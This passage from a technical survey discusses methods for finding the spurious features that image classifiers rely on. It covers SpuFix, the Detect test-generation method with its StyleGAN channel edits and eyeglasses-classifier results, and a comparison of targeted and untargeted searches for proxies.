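ConvNeXt-L is more accurate than ViT-B in both pairs but has a lower separation score, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how much a network relies on these proxies. Training first on ImageNet-21k helped, probably because this larger collection has separate labels for things like bird feeders and flags. The adversarially trained network's score is less comparable with the others because Neuhaus and colleagues used that network to rank the photographs. It was also one of the four networks they used to filter them, keeping only photographs that misled at least two.

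SpuFix, the remedy from Neuhaus and colleagues, removes any positive contribution a spurious feature makes to the logit. It needs no retraining and changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 points on the ordinary networks. The improved scores are evidence that these contributions helped cause the errors, especially in the network where the team first found them.

### Detect: weakening the current label

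All these methods start with a label and look for what favours it on other inputs. Detect, the method presented in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weißl and Stocco, 2026), is the strongest evidence that proxies can be found without starting this way. It takes an image and changes one feature of an image generator at a time to lower the classifier's confidence in its current prediction. The paper's "target class" is the class under examination, not a wrong label that the search tries to obtain.

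Chen and colleagues define features by comparing images that differ in only one respect. A feature is relevant if changing it can change the true label, and irrelevant if it never does. An irrelevant feature is spurious if, for some pair of images x and x′ that differ only in that feature,

|F(x′) − F(x)| > τ,

where F is the logit of the class under examination and τ is a threshold. In a test for eyeglasses, the glasses themselves are relevant. Eyebrows are irrelevant, so if raising them greatly changes the logit for "eyeglasses", they are a spurious feature.

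Detect uses StyleGAN, whose 9,088 internal channels each tend to control one visible attribute:

1. Generate an image and estimate how quickly the logit changes with each channel.
2. Keep the most influential channels in each layer, and shift them one at a time by a fixed amount that lowers confidence.
3. Record the channels that reduce the logit's size by more than 40%.
4. Show a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, the original image, the changed image and a map of the differences. It judges whether the relevant attribute has changed, and a majority vote over several images settles each channel.
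5. For relevant channels, look for the smallest shift that changes the predicted label.

Detect therefore uses different failure criteria for irrelevant and relevant features. If the feature is irrelevant, a large fall in confidence counts as a failure because the classifier should have ignored the feature. If the feature is relevant, a changed label may be correct, so the vision-language model relabels the new image, and the classifier fails if its prediction differs from that new label.

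If α is the rate at which the logit rises with a channel, and ε is the size of the shift, the shifts are

binary classifier: −ε × sign(α) × sign(logit)

multiclass classifier: −ε × sign(α).

A binary classifier has a single logit, which is positive if the classifier detects the attribute and negative if it doesn't. Weakening a "no" therefore means raising the logit, so the binary rule includes the logit's sign. The multiclass rule always lowers the logit of the class being examined.

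Chen and colleagues tested two eyeglasses classifiers, a fully trained ResNet-50 and SWAG, a transformer in which only a small final part was trained on the task. The counts below include only changed images that greatly lowered the classifier's confidence, and only channels that did this for more than one image.

| Eyeglasses classifier | Test accuracy | Relevant feature changed | Spurious feature changed | Spurious share |
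|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.70% | 329 images | 86 images | 21% |
| SWAG | 99.17% | 55 images | 113 images | 67% |

The two classifiers have nearly the same accuracy but respond to different features. ResNet-50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG's included lighting and face width. Chen and colleagues report that, counted by channel, 65% of ResNet-50's influential features were relevant, compared with 41% of SWAG's. Those percentages are less reliable because the relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the number of channels used (104 against 94 for ResNet-50, and 95 against 60 for SWAG). Some channels must have been counted as both, despite the majority vote.

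They compared these results with those from SpRAy, which groups heat maps of the pixels behind each prediction. The heat maps repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses, so it was unclear whether the classifier was responding to the glasses or to something next to them. Detect distinguishes these possibilities better because it changes an attribute and observes the effect. But neither classifier had a deliberately planted proxy, so there was no known answer to check the vision-language model's judgements against.

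The eyeglasses results are also weaker evidence against targeted tests than they seem, because the targeted and untargeted objectives are the same when there are only two possible answers. A car detector that recognises many kinds of object is a better counterexample. Without aiming at any other label, Detect found that the detector's confidence in "car" depended on colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint. For dog breeds, Chen and colleagues generated images near the boundary but didn't look for spurious features, because they thought the classifier's errors there came more from confusing similar breeds.

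On those boundary tests, Detect made smaller changes than Mimicry, which blends an image with one of another label, and took less time on every task. Detect got closer to the boundary on glasses and, in its simplified form, on gender. Mimicry got closer on cars, and neither was clearly closer on dogs.

Detect can miss features that change the label, as the original four-label example shows. A's logit is 2 for every input, so its rate of change is zero and Detect would find no influential feature of an input labelled A. But raising x₂ to just over 0.5 changes the label to C, because it raises C's logit without changing A's. A test that examines only A's logit can't detect this. Measuring the margin between the current label's logit and the highest other logit would solve the problem.

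### Which proxies each objective can expose

A proxy can help an input keep its current label or help an input of another kind gain that label. For example, if a classifier uses bird feeders as a proxy for "hummingbird", removing the feeder from a photograph of a hummingbird should lower the score for that label, so a test like Detect could expose the proxy. Adding a feeder to a photograph of a bee can change its label to "hummingbird", so a search aimed at that label could also expose the proxy. Either approach can work with suitable seeds when the proxy is common in the label's ordinary images.

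Some proxies are much easier to find with a targeted objective than an untargeted one, or the reverse. In Casper and colleagues' network, adding a smiley emoji produces the label "bullfrog". Ordinary photographs of bullfrogs contain no emoji to remove, so a tester has to raise the score for "bullfrog" on other images. An untargeted search might add an emoji, but only if that were an easy way to reach some wrong label. Neuhaus and colleagues describe the opposite case, a classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach because there is no grass. An untargeted search can expose this dependence by replacing the grass in a photograph of a cow, whatever label the classifier then returns. A search aimed at "boat" could succeed by adding parts of a boat and leaving the grass in place.

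A direct comparison would need both kinds of planted proxy in the same networks, along with clean networks to measure false alarms. Both searches would have to use the same generator, starting seeds and total number of steps. The tester couldn't give the targeted search the affected label, so that search would have to divide its steps among all the labels. People who didn't know which objective had produced an image would then try to name the proxy.

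None of the experiments above with planted or accidental proxies makes this comparison. Casper and colleagues gave every method the target label, Dunn and colleagues planted faults but ran only targeted tests, and Chen and colleagues tested Detect without planting any proxies.
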